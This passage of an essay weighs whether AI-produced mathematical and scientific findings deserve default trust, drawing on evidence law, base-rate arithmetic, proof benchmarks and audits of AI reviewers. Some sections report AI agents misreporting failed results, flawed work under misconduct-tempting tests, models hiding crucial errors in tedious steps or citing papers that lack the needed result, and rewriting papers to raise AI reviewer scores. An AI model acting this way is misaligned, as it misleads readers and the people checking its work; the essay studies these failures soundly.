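The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change the part on hearsay, where the agenda had placed the draft. A later set could still include the draft, but procedure rules probably can't abolish the computer presumption. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026), the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The computer presumption is also common law. So far it remains in force, despite the scandal, the call for evidence and two attempts in Parliament to abolish it.

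### Rules 702 and 707 in the United States

American federal courts take the opposite approach to expert testimony, placing the burden of proof on the party that offers it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that party must show the judge, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that reliable methods produced it, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. The rule did not state the preponderance standard until it was amended in 2023. Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the reason for the amendment: many judges had been letting doubtful experts testify and leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give them.

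Rule 702 requires both that methods be reliable and that they be applied properly. In machine-written research, a model's record may show that its methods are reliable, but it doesn't show that the model applied them properly in a particular manuscript.

Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. If an expert uses an AI system to reach her opinion, a judge can examine the system along with the opinion. But a police officer who reports a match from facial recognition software isn't an expert, so the rule doesn't clearly apply, and nobody can cross-examine the software.

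The advisory committee, a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the evidence rules, tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. In May 2025, it voted 8–1 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's conditions if the same evidence would count as expert testimony from a person. The version that Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

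Some commenters thought there was no problem yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026), the lawyer Thomas Allman asked for a separate rule that would presume unreliable black-box evidence inadmissible unless there was good cause to admit it. Others feared that any rule for AI evidence without an expert would encourage people to offer it. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that existing law already allows this.

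In May 2026 the committee decided not to go ahead for now, but it rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" rather than anything machine-generated. Whoever offers the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. The other side would also be entitled to enough notice to prepare a reply.

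In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments* (2026), which went out for comment in August, omits Rule 707 and includes only two evidence rules, 104 and 902. The committee arranged an October symposium on whether a rule on AI evidence is necessary at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a paper from LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants.

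For now, the United States has a demanding rule for human experts but an uncertain one for machines that do the same job. A stricter rule for machines would not solve everything, because a police force that buys facial recognition software may be no more able to examine how it works than the defendant is.

### How far Horizon resembles research

Misra lost because she had to point to a fault that she had no means of finding. The examiner who doubts the student's lemma has the proof in front of him, and with enough time and skill he can find any step that fails. Presuming the lemma correct would therefore make his job harder, but not impossible.

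A reader who doubts an AI agent's experiment is closer to Misra's position, because only the producer can open the log of failed tests. If the producer also sells the model being tested, it has a financial interest in the result, as the Post Office had in the shortfalls it alleged. A rule that the finding stands until somebody identifies a specific error would then protect the finding because outsiders can't see the log, even if the finding is wrong.

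Horizon's errors went uncorrected partly because sub-postmasters didn't know about one another. Many who called the helpline were told that nobody else was having trouble. Researchers who separately fail to reproduce a machine-written result could each blame themselves in the same way, so even a mild presumption in favor of machine findings requires a public record of failed attempts. OpenAI's repository keeps old versions of each paper, which helps after OpenAI has accepted an error, but it doesn't show readers whether others are stuck at the same point.

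Horizon differs from the lemma case in other ways. A criminal court has to reach a verdict, whereas a mathematician can wait, or publish a theorem that openly assumes the lemma. Mathematicians also gain credit for finding a mistake in a famous proof, so many people have a reason to look for one and are free to do so. And the student chooses to risk using the lemma and would bear much of the loss herself. Misra, who never chose to trust Horizon's figures over her own account, was more like a patient whose doctor relies on a false finding.

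Default trust is easiest to defend for proofs that a reader can follow and whose failure would mostly harm the people who chose to use them. For experiments, the producer should have to release its logs before its findings are presumed correct. A reader who asks for the logs and doesn't get them should be free to ignore the finding without saying what is wrong with it.

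## The case for doubting machine findings by default

An examiner can have good reason to doubt the student's lemma even if he can't find an error in it. If most lemmas from the same model are false, this one probably is too, unless somebody has checked it carefully enough to tell whether it is true. Statisticians call the share of true claims in such a pool the base rate. Several groups have now measured this rate, or something close to it, for AI systems.

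### The argument from base rates

Suppose a model produces 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and a referee accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. She accepts 90 true claims and 180 false ones, so only a third of the claims she accepts are true. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were true, the same referee would accept 810 true claims and 20 false ones, and about 98% of the claims she accepted would be true.

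In general, let π be the share of a producer's claims that are true, s the share of true claims that pass the check, and f the share of false claims that pass it. The share of accepted claims that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied this reasoning to medicine, where the check is usually a statistical test. He concluded that for most study designs, a claimed finding is more likely to be false than true. A finding is even less likely to be true when studies are small, when researchers test many hypotheses or can choose among many ways to analyse the data, and when somebody has money at stake. Some of these conditions can apply to AI agents, which can test hundreds of hypotheses and may be run by the companies that sell them.

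In a response to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. But they found his argument partly circular, because his model lets almost no study provide strong evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the share of true findings in his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%, depending on the study design. That range makes the title of his original paper look too sweeping, but it also explains why "are machine findings reliable?" is a poor question, since the answer depends on which machine produced them and how.

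Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version of the formula, in which the odds after the check equal the odds before it times s/f. The referee's s/f is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so her approval raises odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 2. The student needs odds of 5 to 1 before she uses a lemma she hasn't checked herself, so this referee's approval is enough if at least 53% of the model's lemmas are true before the check. The engineer needs odds of 500 to 1, so the model would have to be right more than 99% of the time before the check for her approval to be enough.

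Approval from a second, independent referee multiplies the odds by 4.5 again. This raises the chance that a claim from the weaker model is true from 33% to 69%, and a third approval raises it to 91%. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) makes this point about replication in medicine. A low base rate is therefore a reason to check a claim more, but not necessarily a reason to give up on it.

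### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia checks its own answers, and it judged 212 of them potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what mathematicians made of those answers. They found 12 too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200 as follows:

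| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but somebody had already solved the problem | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Of the answers that passed Aletheia's own check, 31.5% were correct as mathematics and 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. By either measure, the student should not have used any of them without a further check.

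Dividing the 13 useful answers by the 700 problems does not give a success rate, though people sometimes call it one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that the 13 include solutions Aletheia found in the literature, and that the site had never established that all 700 problems were open.

Finding out whether somebody had already solved a problem took longer than judging whether an answer was correct, and the count of new solutions fell from nine to four as the mathematicians searched. One answer was close to a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. Experts could also disagree about correctness. Five graded an answer that relied on "standard comparison theorems" without spelling them out. Four accepted it and one did not, and further discussion didn't resolve their disagreement.

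These figures are already out of date. By July 2026, *From Solvers to Research* listed at least 57 results on Erdős problems that AI systems had reached without significant human help and for which nobody had found an earlier solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems, with a Lean proof for every one.

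### First Proof

The First Proof project shows the trend more clearly because its organisers ran three trials in 2026. For each trial, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues kept the answers to the February problems encrypted while anyone could submit proofs (*First Proof*, 2026).

When the organisers tested public models, the models produced a confident proof of every February problem, but only two of the proofs were correct, Scientific American reported in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI got about five right and Google about six with systems that the public couldn't use, although experts disagreed about one of Google's proofs. OpenAI said that for some problems a person had picked the best of several attempts, so its score doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds.

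In the June trial reported in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to grade 39 anonymous proofs. At least two referees read each proof. A proof passed if it had no errors, or only errors that a specialist could fix without anyone needing to check the correction. The team used much the same procedure in October.

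| Trial | Public model on its own | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| February | 2 of 10 | about 6 of 10 (Google) |
| June | 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 6 or 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
| October | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

ProofCouncil, a program by academic mathematicians and computer scientists, calls commercial models many times and has them check one another's work. Sources differ on its June score. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports six passes and a technical failure on one problem, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports the best result as six or seven.

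The problems differed between trials, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the organisers allowed longer solutions each time, from five pages in February to 12 in October, which suggests that the problems didn't get easier. Costs also fell. First Proof (2026) reports that all ten problems cost $36 to run in October with GPT-6 Astra, down from $117 with its predecessor in June, and $1,888 with ProofCouncil, down from about $3,200.

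In the same October trial, a system built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download, made major errors in all ten of its proofs. Two systems can therefore have base rates of 90% and zero on the same problems in the same week. A single default for all AI proofs will be badly wrong about at least one of them.

ProofCouncil's 90% is above the student's threshold of 83%, and GPT-6 Astra's 70% is below it. But ten problems are a small sample, and a system that was right 70% of the time would still get nine or ten right in about 15% of such trials. The trials also used problems with known, fairly short solutions. An open problem may have no short solution, or the conjecture may be false. In either case, a model that always produces a proof will produce more wrong ones.

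### Reports of experiments

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours and then writes a report. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to test 102 statements from three of the system's reports without seeing the code or papers it had relied on. The scientists confirmed 79.4% of the statements overall. They confirmed 85.5% of those about data and 82.1% of those about the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation, which is usually what a reader wants from a report. The sample came from only three reports, which the system's developers chose as representative.

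Later systems seem to copy numbers more reliably. In a 2025 evaluation cited by *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), Beel and colleagues found incorrect or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. *ScientistCrew* (November 2026) reports that people checked 618 numbers in five AI-written papers by hand and found one wrong. The remaining errors were claims broader than the evidence. One abstract said that mislabelled data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a whole family of methods, when the experiment had tested only one of them. The AI auditor in the system that wrote the paper had passed a similar sentence.

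Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, measured how often a system drew conclusions that didn't match the experiment it had run, or kept too few records for anyone to tell. The rate for their own system was between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and the kind of mismatch. The three systems they compared it with had higher rates in every case, mostly because they made more claims that nobody could verify.

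Missing records matter to the base-rate argument because they limit how reliable a check can be. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues with equal numbers of sound and flawed pieces of research. Audits of the manuscript alone reached the right verdict 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Audits that also had the code, logs and other working files were right 81.5% of the time. If the audits were equally good at recognising sound and flawed work, s/f (the ratio of sound work's pass rate to flawed work's) was about 1.2 without the files and 4.4 with them. A reader who starts at even odds would then be 54% confident in a finding that passed the first kind of audit and 82% confident in one that passed the second.

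Without the logs, even a careful reader can tell very little from the paper about whether its findings are right, so she has to rely on the producer's track record.

### Invented references

References are a useful test of how well existing checks work, because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some references never match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase in unmatched references over the rate before ChatGPT. By August 2025, about 0.4% of references on the preprint server arXiv were probably invented. On SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers, the figure was 1.9%. They estimated nearly 147,000 invented references for 2025 across the four collections they studied.

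A librarian could catch an invented reference in a minute, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them passed arXiv's moderators. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review. In the formula, f was about 0.85 for an error that takes no expertise to find. Referees probably look harder at a proof than at a bibliography, but these figures are a reason not to assume that a published paper was checked thoroughly.

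Fabricated references have kept becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

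Most of these papers have human authors who used AI for some of the work, so the figures don't measure any model's error rate. First Proof's referees thought the best models cited the literature much better in October than in June, but found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten proofs. The scientific record can get worse even as models improve, because more people use them, some use old ones, and many don't check the output.

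### Why a referee may miss a machine's errors

The referee in the example let through 20% of false claims. She may let through more when a machine wrote them, especially if its trainers rewarded it for convincing answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review of research by AI agents, concludes that an agent trained to produce results will sometimes misreport them rather than admit failure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes a test in which researchers put AI systems in situations designed to tempt them into misconduct. The systems failed or produced flawed work in 34.2% of 231 runs. The rate should be lower in ordinary research, which offers fewer such temptations.

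The June referees repeatedly found that systems in the First Proof submissions wrote out the routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes by citing a paper that didn't contain the result they needed. Referees expect close to the opposite, because a human author's care over small steps is a fair sign of care over the large ones. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, complained in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models bury crucial mistakes inside tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, said that some errors were ones nobody who understood the terminology would make.

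Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens repeated checks. Three of the four systems in the June trial relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. On a problem about paper Möbius bands, all three adapted the proof in a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two never cited him, and the third cited him only as background. On another problem, two of the three left out the same earlier work. If a second copy of a model tends to miss what the first copy missed, its approval multiplies the odds by less than another 4.5, and in the worst case leaves them unchanged.

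Machines also have no reputation to lose, though evidence on how much this matters is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with invented references tended to come from people with short publication records. On arXiv, their senior authors had published 62% fewer papers than senior authors on comparable papers. Established researchers may check more carefully because they have more to lose, but they also know the literature better and are more likely to notice a title that doesn't exist.

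In October, First Proof began deducting points for wrong answers, so a system could score higher by submitting nothing than by guessing wrong. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry left several problems unanswered. A producer could apply the same rule to a research model and publish how often it declined to answer. Readers would then have some reason to treat a submitted proof as more than the model's best guess.

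### Judging a claim by its source

Before anyone has read a proof, its source is some of the best evidence available about whether it is valid, so it is fair to doubt a proof more because a machine wrote it. But validity doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it is unfair for readers to keep doubting it because of its source after they have better evidence.

The source of a claim matters little once the claim has passed a strict check. Suppose a check passes 90% of true claims and only one in 1,000 false ones. Even if just 10% of a model's claims are true, 99% of those that pass will be true. Lean is at least this good at rejecting invalid proofs, so a reader who has a Lean proof of the statement she needs can mostly ignore which model wrote it. An unaided reading of an experimental report may be barely better than chance as a check, so a reader who relies on one still has to consider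 the source.

Sceptics also tend to lump different AI systems together. Aletheia's 2025 error rate is little reason to doubt GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3's failures are little reason to doubt ProofCouncil. But readers need to know which system wrote a paper before they can apply the right error rate, and a producer who wants credit for using a good model should have to name it.

### Human error

Some human research also has high error rates. Moonesinghe and colleagues cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times held up consistently. Mathematicians make mistakes too. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a collection of 350 difficult problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI models. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems after an AI-assisted review first raised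 concerns.

A reader who would refuse to accept a machine-written paper with an 80% chance of being right should also refuse a human-written paper with the same chance. The objection is right on this point. Default scepticism would be hard to defend if it applied only to machines, and geneticists could reasonably have been more sceptical of one another's work.

The same rule might still lead to more checking of machine-written work, for two reasons. Referees have spent their careers learning to spot human mistakes, so they may miss more of a machine's. And a system that can write hundreds of papers a day can exhaust the people who would normally find the errors later. Neither reason applies to a model that has a good measured record and supplies proofs that a program can check.

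### True results that nobody uses

Mathematicians would have lost very little by doubting machine findings by default in December 2025. If they had ignored all 200 of Aletheia's graded answers, they would have avoided 137 flawed ones and missed four apparently new results. Feng and colleagues say that none of the four would merit a research paper by itself.

Ten months later, anyone who ignored ProofCouncil's ten First Proof answers would have lost nine correct proofs to avoid one bad one. A field that adopted a sceptical rule in January, on the best evidence then available, would have had good reason to reconsider it by October. Any such rule should probably expire after about six months unless somebody measures the error rate again. First Proof plans another trial for January 2027, which would be soon enough for mathematics. There is no comparable series of trials for experiments, where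 most published audits cover a handful of papers and are done by the people who built the system.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Default scepticism works only if readers know which papers a machine wrote. He and Bu (2026), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, studied 5,114 journals and found that 70% had a policy on AI, usually a requirement to disclose its use. Signs of AI writing increased just as much at those journals as at the others. They also analysed the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 (roughly 0.1%) disclosed using AI.

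The 0.1% figure overstates the dishonesty because many of those authors hadn't used AI. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) gives a more useful figure from the same research. Of the papers suspected of being written with AI tools, about one in 40 disclosed it. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to only 0.43% in early 2025. The study concerns help with writing, which some authors may not have thought worth mentioning. Someone who had a model produce the main theorem might feel more obliged to say so, but would also have more to lose by admitting it.

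The authors in this study mostly risked embarrassment, but default scepticism would add a practical penalty for disclosing AI use. Suppose a journal requires a 30-day independent check of any paper whose authors say that a machine wrote it. Honest authors would lose a month that dishonest ones wouldn't, so some would stop disclosing. Papers without a label would soon include a good deal of unchecked machine work, and readers would trust them more than they should. Stenberg's form at curl, which asked people whether they had used AI, failed in much this way after a handful of honest answers.

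The solution is to base the burden of proof on the evidence that comes with a paper, not on who or what wrote it. A journal could require code and logs with every experimental paper, and send any long proof without a formal version to an extra referee. Authors would then gain nothing by hiding a model's part in the work. Human authors would have to do more, and many would resent it, but the gene studies suggest that some of them should have been doing this extra work already.

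## What counts as having verified a claim

A journal that requires code, logs or a formal proof has to know what would satisfy it. In a trial, a judge or jury decides whether a party has done enough to discharge its burden of proof, but nobody makes that decision about a lemma. OpenAI could call the zeta paper verified because Lean accepted the proof, while a referee might first want a specialist to read all 199 pages. Unless they have agreed on what verification involves, neither can show that the other is wrong.

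### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) divides a check into three parts. The claim is what the author states in the paper. The artefact is what somebody runs, such as a Lean file or a statistical script. The verdict is the result, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A reliable tool gives the right verdict on the artefact, but it can't ensure that the artefact matches the claim.

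They illustrate this with the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. An AI agent had to check it with Lean and two other mathematical programs. The agent noticed that 0.37 could be exact or rounded, and tested both readings. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so Lean proved that the exact reading is false and the rounded one true. Only the author knows which she meant, so if the agent had tested only the rounded reading, it could have reported the claim as proved to an author who meant the exact value.

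Statement fidelity is the match between what a check established and what the author claimed. For Eigner and colleagues, the check and the claim must have the same objects, assumptions and conclusion, down to every number, and everything the claim mentions has to exist. Agreement among several AI systems doesn't show that an artefact meets this standard, because they may all have misread a sentence in the same way. Eigner and colleagues' own method is open to this problem, since a single model writes the artefacts for all three programs. They have published a trial of the method on only two claims.

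### What a Lean proof leaves open

The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from Adam Mickiewicz University, describe the meaning of the formal statement as the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee. But Lean also can't guarantee that the proof it checked is the one in the paper.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factors in its Lean version, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is safe to use, but anyone who learns the method from the original proof will learn a mistake.

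Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in one of OpenAI's best-known results, its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI announced the solution on 8 September with a full Lean version, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). One lemma in OpenAI's paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The main theorem isn't in doubt, because the Lean code proves it in a slightly different way. Bastounis and colleagues say only that Lean hasn't checked the written lemma, not that the lemma is false.

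That matters to the doctoral student, who wants a lemma rather than a main theorem. A lemma in one of the 300 October papers with formalised main results could be just as unchecked as a lemma in the other 419 papers, unless someone has matched it to a theorem in the Lean code.

### Whether a program could check the translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always tell whether a faithful translation into Lean is possible. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution in whole numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, where none of the numbers can be negative, then x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so there is no smallest n without one, and r is undefined.

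A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate the remark. But Lean defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so a careless translation gives n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts it. To avoid this error every time, a program would have to decide, for any equation, whether such an n exists. A proof based on the work on Hilbert's tenth problem shows that no program can do this, even with the help of an imaginary device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop.

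The result is about every possible text, so it is only a weak reason to doubt a particular translation. No algorithm can solve every equation in whole numbers either, yet mathematicians solve particular ones all the time. A number theorist can read the nine-line Lean statement of the zeta theorem and make sure it is the right one.

A better reason for concern is how translation has gone in practice. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code, all of which Lean accepted. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations preserved the meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. One said Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but he couldn't find a single accurate one. These comments cover only particular books, and newer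 models may do better.

### Certificates, reruns and replications

For some claims, a producer can supply a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a simple program can check, though many claims have none. For example, 2x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals 2(x − 1)² + 3. An unreliable program could find that rewriting by trial and error, and anyone can confirm it by multiplying out. Eigner and colleagues recommend this arrangement because a mistake by the program that finds the certificate can make the check fail but can't make a false statement pass. The checker still has to be sound, and someone has to make sure that this is the expression the author cares about.

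Rerunning an author's code shows that the code and data produce the published numbers, but not that the code does what the paper describes. The script might leave out different patients than the paper says, or use a different statistical test. Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that code is correct either. Eigner and colleagues mention a standard set of programming problems for AI models. When researchers made its tests more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had passed turned out to be wrong.

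A stricter check is to write the analysis again from the paper's description, preferably in another programming language. Eigner and colleagues built a tool that does this in Python and R and compares the results number by number. If the results match, the arithmetic is probably right for that data and analysis plan, but the plan could still be wrong for the question, or the data could be bad.

An independent replication collects new data, so it can expose errors that a rerun would repeat. Rerunning Geoffrey Chang's program would have inverted his protein structures again, whereas the Swiss group's new structure exposed the error. But a replication can share a flaw in the original study's design. If two laboratories measure honesty with the same questionnaire, and it actually measures politeness, they may get the same misleading answer.

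### An audit of ten proofs

Experts have fairly closely examined the ten AI-written proofs that OpenAI released with Lean versions on 1 August 2026. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of these proofs, with at least one for each problem, and found that no confirmed error in a main result remained. They caution that this isn't the same as 18 referees each reconstructing a proof. Some reviewers worked through the constants or lemmas, while others looked mainly at the overall structure.

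The reviewers were least satisfied with a proof about Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One asked for minor revisions, but another thought several steps were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki record this as "verification incomplete", which they distinguish from a confirmed error, a gap in the proof, and a missing calculation that a reader can fill in. Those labels would be useful to any journal, because a referee who writes only that she found no mistakes doesn't tell the editor how thoroughly she checked.

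The audit also includes a mistake by the auditors. They objected to a step in a proof about quantum games because a formula appeared to use the probability of winning where it needed the probability of losing. OpenAI's formula had a bar over one symbol, which changed winning to losing, but the bar was lost when software extracted the text from the PDF. The objection was correct for the extracted text. People who check a proof by reading it are also checking a particular copy, which can differ from what the author wrote.

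Later papers by other researchers provided another kind of evidence. OpenAI had proved that finding the nearest point in a lattice stays hard even if one accepts a point up to n^(1/400) times as far away as the nearest one, where n is the number of dimensions. Song then published a proof for a factor of almost n^(1/8). If Song's proof is correct and both papers define the problem in the same way, it implies OpenAI's result. Zhou found a pair of groups that disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, but OpenAI had claimed an infinite family of them. Zhou's work therefore confirms that the conjecture is false, but doesn't confirm all of OpenAI's theorem.

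The Sienickis acknowledge that they aren't independent of what they are assessing, since they organised the reviews, wrote some of them and used AI to help write the audit. The Lean proofs are stronger evidence that the main theorems are true. The reviewers' main contribution was to examine the written arguments, which Lean doesn't check.

### Who deserves the credit

A proof checker cannot show whether an idea is new. OpenAI first announced that the August problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians disputed this within days, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

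Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the result on packing balls in high-dimensional space depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented it as its own. He called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge made a milder complaint about a result in group theory, which combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI changed its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. It told Scientific American that it takes responsibility for the results being correct and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians.

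The dispute doesn't affect whether anyone may use the theorems. But an author who calls a result new makes a second claim, which the evidence for the theorem doesn't support. Proving that nobody has had an idea before is also hard. It could be reasonable to require the producer to describe how it searched the literature, and to withdraw the word "new" if somebody finds an earlier source.

### Review by another AI

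Researchers test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers catch. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. This table gives the best detection rate for each kind of error, and different reviewers did best on different kinds.

| Planted error | Astrophysics papers | Machine learning papers |
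|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inconsistent numbers | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% |
| General, such as contradictions | 82% | 84% |
| Misreported citations | 47% | 60% |
| All errors (best single system) | 71% | 81% |

The choice of model made a large difference. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught about 61% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small models that their developers had trained for reviewing caught less than 3%. An editor who is told only that "an AI reviewed the paper" therefore learns very little about how well it was checked.

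Misreported citations were hard to catch because a reviewer may have to look up the cited paper. The coding agent Claude Code could have downloaded papers during the astrophysics test but never did. The system that scored 47% has to fetch them. Zubeldia and colleagues built that system themselves, so its score warrants some caution.

Other tests gave similar results. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so a second opinion is worth much more when it comes from a different model. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system caught 71.6% of planted errors across eight fields, and six models together caught 83.3%.

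The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. He had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that it was missing. Failing to notice omissions is a serious weakness when an AI agent has run 20 tests and reported only the one that worked.

AI reviewers also raise false alarms. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers, and he didn't measure how many were right. A person who needs five minutes to judge each comment would spend more than four hours on every paper. Zubeldia and colleagues found that for most systems, fewer than 10% of objections to the unaltered papers were clearly false. But objections to the mathematics were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI models did most of the judging, so these rates are uncertain.

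Authors can fool AI reviewers without changing the science. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers using each paper's first AI review. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average. No conference rule forbids this, since authors may use AI to improve their writing. The AI reviewers also agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people.

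Baumann and colleagues then compared human and AI scores for 8,015 conference papers. When an accepted paper was paired with a rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. Acceptance doesn't prove quality, however. They also cite a survey at the AAAI-26 conference in which participants preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors.

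Newer models than those in these tests probably catch more errors. For now, an AI reviewer's objections are more useful than its approval, because an objection can identify a particular step for someone to check. Approval is weak evidence when the reviewer misses a quarter of the errors, and weaker still if the paper's producer chose the reviewer and could rewrite the paper until it passed.

### Prompts and failed attempts

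The computer scientist Elchanan Mossel thinks that some claims about AI research aren't yet scientific at all. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be one that evidence could refute. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that reports of language models reasoning their way to new discoveries fail this test, for four reasons:

- Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so the "discovery" may already have been in it, perhaps in another language.
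- Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the result.
- Without the prompts and the full record of the interaction, readers can't tell how much a person contributed.
- Without the failed attempts, the successes look more impressive than they are.

He would require producers to publish the training method, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and the complete transcript.

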